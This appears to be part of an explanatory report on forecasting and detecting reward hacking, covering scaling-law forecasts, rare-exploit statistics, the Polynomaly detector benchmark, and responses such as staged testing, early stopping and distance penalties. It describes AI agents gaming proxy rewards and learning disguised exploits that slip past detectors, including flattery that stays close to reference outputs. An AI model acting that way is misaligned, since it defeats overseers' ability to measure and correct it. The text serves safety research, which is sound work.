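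A forecast can also fail when growth is smooth. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to bring an AI model up to a fixed safety standard as a sum of power laws, one for each kind of risk. If the exponents differ, a single power law fitted to small models underestimates how fast the total grows in large ones. Suppose a model of size N needs 10N^0.5 + 0.1N^1.5 hours of safety training. That is 10.1 hours at size 1 and 34.8 at size 10. A power law through those two values predicts about 413 hours at size 1,000, but the formula gives about 3,480, mostly from the second term, which was too small at sizes 1 and 10 to affect the fit much.

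### Forecasts that have worked

Some forecasts of bad behaviour succeed, including forecasts of abrupt changes. The best example is the tool *SimHack*, which learned from ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then predicted when a model with 4 billion would start to hack in at least half of its answers. Its error for the median onset was 11.3%, less than half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

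The tool needed the same pool of problems for both models, hacks that a program could recognise, and a sample of the larger model's answers from before training. It also has to learn from the small runs how hacking spreads, so it would have little to learn from if small models never hacked, as in the highway merge.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would make it worse in a specific way, such as making it more deceptive. They fitted their method to 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones. On questions split evenly between yes and no, it was right 69.7% of the time. The method relied mainly on an AI system's reading of the training data. It beat forecasters that were given weaker models' results from the same training. Pan and colleagues warn about this kind of projection from weaker models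 to stronger ones. But the test covered only known kinds of failure, supervised fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions.

A third approach is to make the change happen at a lower level of capability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a task made an ability appear in less capable models. They could predict from small models alone whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times more compute. A similar test for reward hacking would be to train a small agent on the exploit. If a small traffic network can learn to stop on the ramp when rewarded for doing so, its size is not what prevents it from hacking.

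### How often is the true reward visible?

Developers need projections mainly when they decide whether to train a stronger model. They can test the model itself before releasing it, so the first premise leaves out some of what they know by then. But the test is only as good as their measure of true reward.

The second premise therefore matters more, and it holds better for some tasks than for others. Anyone with a record of journeys can compute commute times, and anyone watching one rollout would notice a car that never leaves the ramp. Public anger at early restrictions is much harder to measure. The simulator replaces it with a formula, and a real government would learn about it only after imposing the restrictions.

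### Warning signs outside the reward curves

The third premise is the most doubtful, because an average can hide rare exploits. The table below uses the two-policy model again, where the exploit overtakes the intended policy at a capability of 4, but with a little randomness added to the agent (τ = 0.3).

| Capability | Share of rollouts that use the exploit | Log-odds of the exploit | Average true reward |
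|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | −10.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.13% | −6.7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.4% | −3.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 97% | 3.3 | 1.3 |

True reward rises until just before the collapse, but the log-odds of using the exploit increase by the same amount at every step in capability. A researcher who measured them at capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 could predict the switch at 4. Collecting enough data is difficult, though. At a capability of 2, only about one rollout in 790 uses the exploit, so a sample of 30 has a 4% chance of including one that does. At 3, the chance is 65%. If weaker agents cannot reach the exploit at all, researchers cannot estimate the log-odds from their rollouts.

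Research on forecasting rare outputs from language models gives mixed results. The work described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* used a small sample of queries to extrapolate the risk of harmful behaviour to up to a thousand times more queries. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that, for each of the eleven pretrained models tested, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for at least one larger number of prompts. At each model's worst point, the forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, and larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. Both kinds of forecast concern a single model, whereas predicting a phase transition also requires projecting from one model to the next.

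Someone who already knows the exploit can program it by hand, measure how the proxy rewards of the exploit and the intended policy grow with capability, and estimate the capability level at which they will be equal. But a developer who knew the exploit would usually do better to fix the proxy.

Language models may also be able to explain an exploit before they use it regularly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, this ability appeared about 40 training steps before regular use. Reading the model's written reasoning would have been a weaker check than asking it directly, because nearly a third of the understanding of exploits that direct questions revealed did not appear there. The early warning came within a single training run, for exploits the experimenters had planted, so it does not show that a smaller model would have given the same warning about a larger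 one.

### Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting bad policies

Pan and colleagues expected little warning, so they also looked for ways to recognise a bad agent without seeing its true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, uses the labelled traffic and epidemic agents. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked, and an unknown one. It must give the unknown policy a higher score if that policy is problematic.

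Their own detectors measure how differently the two policies would act. The unknown agent runs in the simulator, and at regular intervals the detector compares its probabilities for each action with those the trusted agent would have in the same situation. The comparison takes place every ten steps in traffic and every day in the epidemic. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, the distances are

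Jensen–Shannon = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2,

Hellinger = ½ Σ (√p − √q)².

For example, suppose the trusted government would raise the stage of regulation with probability 0.1, lower it with probability 0.1 and keep it with probability 0.8. If the unknown one would raise it with probability 0.8, lower it with probability 0.1 and keep it with probability 0.1, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.31 and the Hellinger distance is 0.33. The detector then takes either the mean or the range of all the distances in a rollout.

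The main measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing averages 50%.

| Flaw in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
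| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed for commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, lane changes | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one case. The detectors differ most in the epidemic case, where pairing each of six problematic agents with each of seven acceptable ones gives 42 pairs. The mean Jensen–Shannon distance ranks 19 of these pairs correctly, and the range of the Hellinger distance ranks 37 correctly. A random ranking would get at least 37 right only about once in 90 tries, so the higher score is probably not luck.

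One likely reason for the contrast is that the problematic governments behave unusually on only a few days. If an agent differs from the trusted one by 0.33 on six days out of 200 and matches it on the rest, its mean distance is 0.01 and its range is 0.33. A harmless agent that differs by 0.02 every day has a higher mean but a range of zero. This explanation helps only in hindsight. The three detectors have similar averages over the five cases, between 68% and 73%, so a developer with a new task and no labels would not know which to use.

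A deeper problem is that an agent can differ from the trusted one because it is better. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), an earlier version of their paper on correlated proxies, illustrates this with a robot that waters tomatoes. Its proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. A robot that exploits the sprinkler chooses actions more like a safe robot's than a robot that waters more tomatoes does, but the better robot's occupancy measure is closer to the safe robot's. In the paper's experiments, comparing occupancy measures was also much better than comparing actions at identifying agents that hacked their rewards.

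Occupancy measures come with a guarantee too. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, two policies' average discounted rewards differ by at most

Σ |μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a)|,

whatever the true reward is. An agent at a distance of 0.1 from the trusted policy can therefore be worse by at most 0.1. A large distance proves nothing either way, so a detector based on it can still raise false alarms.

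Even a perfect detector of this kind would not forecast a phase transition. It would recognise an agent that had already passed one.

### Why agents learn to evade a detector

Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could include a detector in the training objective, so that agents learn to avoid whatever it flags. To give an invented example, training could subtract ten times the detector's score from the proxy reward. Pan and colleagues add that the agent would then learn to get around the detector, which would have to withstand deliberate evasion.

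| Policy | Proxy reward | Detector's score | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Obvious exploit | 11 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Disguised exploit | 10.5 | 0.05 | 10 |

The penalty removes the obvious exploit but makes the disguised one the best choice, so the detector's results would wrongly suggest that the problem had gone away. A language model can disguise an exploit easily. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, for example, that a model can adopt a flattering tone while its outputs stay very close to the original ones by the usual measure of distance.

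In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to build a detector that is harder to evade. They train one model to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model and another to recognise the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The second model also helped suppress exploits in areas where it had not been trained. But it trains only on exploits the first model can find, and a more capable agent might find others.

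Keeping the detector out of training reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. If every training run produces a hacking agent and the detector misses one in ten, a developer who retrains until an agent passes will release a hacking agent after ten attempts on average.

### Testing at closely spaced levels

A developer can instead increase capability in small steps and test the agent at each one. Anthropic adopted such a rule for dangerous capabilities, though not specifically for reward hacking. According to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the original policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. A 2024 revision extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on Risk Reports, which came every three to six months under version 3.0, according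 to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. A schedule based only on dates would not limit how much a model's capability can grow between tests.

The cost of training the smaller networks depends on the size of the steps between networks. If training cost is proportional to network size and each network is k times as large as the last, the smaller networks together cost about 1/(k − 1) times as much as the largest. They cost about a third as much as the largest with fourfold steps, about the same with doublings, and about ten times as much with steps of 10%.

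Testing after each small increase in capability ensures that someone tests the first agent past the threshold, but it doesn't predict where the threshold is. In the highway merge, the full loss occurs as soon as cars stop on the ramp, so developers have to test the agent before anyone uses it. They also have to space the tests along the right measure of capability. If they test only when a network's size changes, finer control or more training could take it past a threshold without anyone testing it.

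### Sampling the true reward during training

Developers can check the true reward of a few rollouts throughout training without assuming where the threshold is. This works best when the change is large. Suppose a developer checks four rollouts at each update. If half of all rollouts suddenly become hacks, the chance of seeing none at the next update is only 6%. If 5% become hacks, that chance is 81%, and the chance of seeing none over ten updates is still 13%.

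Measuring the true reward may require running a complete test suite or paying an expert, and it has to be done before the agent does any harm. An expert's judgement is also a stand-in for what the designers want, so an agent trained on it may learn to exploit it too.

The developer then has to fix whatever the checks reveal, and a partial fix may achieve little. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the experimenters took a model that was already hacking and closed two of the three weaknesses in its tests. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of its outputs exploited the remaining weakness, depending on which one was left open.

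### Stopping early

Early stopping helps only if the agent behaves well at some point during training. The Riverraid agent and the 14-billion-parameter coding model both did. A large traffic network may never learn to merge, in which case there is no good earlier version to go back to.

The developer also has to know when to stop training, since the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. The stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived avoids this problem, but it gives up a considerable amount of true reward. A forecast from *SimHack* could give a rough deadline, but the onset it predicts is the point where half the answers are already hacks. The tool may be more useful for choosing the order of training problems. Orders chosen with its help delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, and before the onset the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly than with the usual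 orders.

### Limiting capability

The most direct response is to keep the agent below the threshold, with a smaller network, coarser actions or less training. This gives up whatever a more capable agent would have done well, such as the better flying in Riverraid. It also works only if the threshold stays where tests found it. A cap on network size may not be enough if longer training or a better algorithm lets a small network find the same exploit.

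Penalising an agent for moving away from a trusted policy also limits what it can do, but more selectively. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalties based on occupancy measures. In traffic, agents trained with one of these at its best strength improved on the base policy 84% as much as agents trained on the true reward. The figure was 86% in glucose control and 11% in the epidemic. However, finding the best strength required the true reward, and in traffic there was little room for error in setting it.

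In some environments, no penalty on distance from the trusted policy can prevent an exploit while still allowing improvement. Suppose the trusted policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a better policy earns 12 at a distance of 1, and an exploit earns 20 at a distance of 3. The agent prefers the better policy to the trusted one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, and to the exploit only if the penalty is above 4. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable penalty strength in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each, and in many cases none existed. If an exploit's proxy reward is large enough, a developer may have to choose between allowing the exploit and giving up the improvement.
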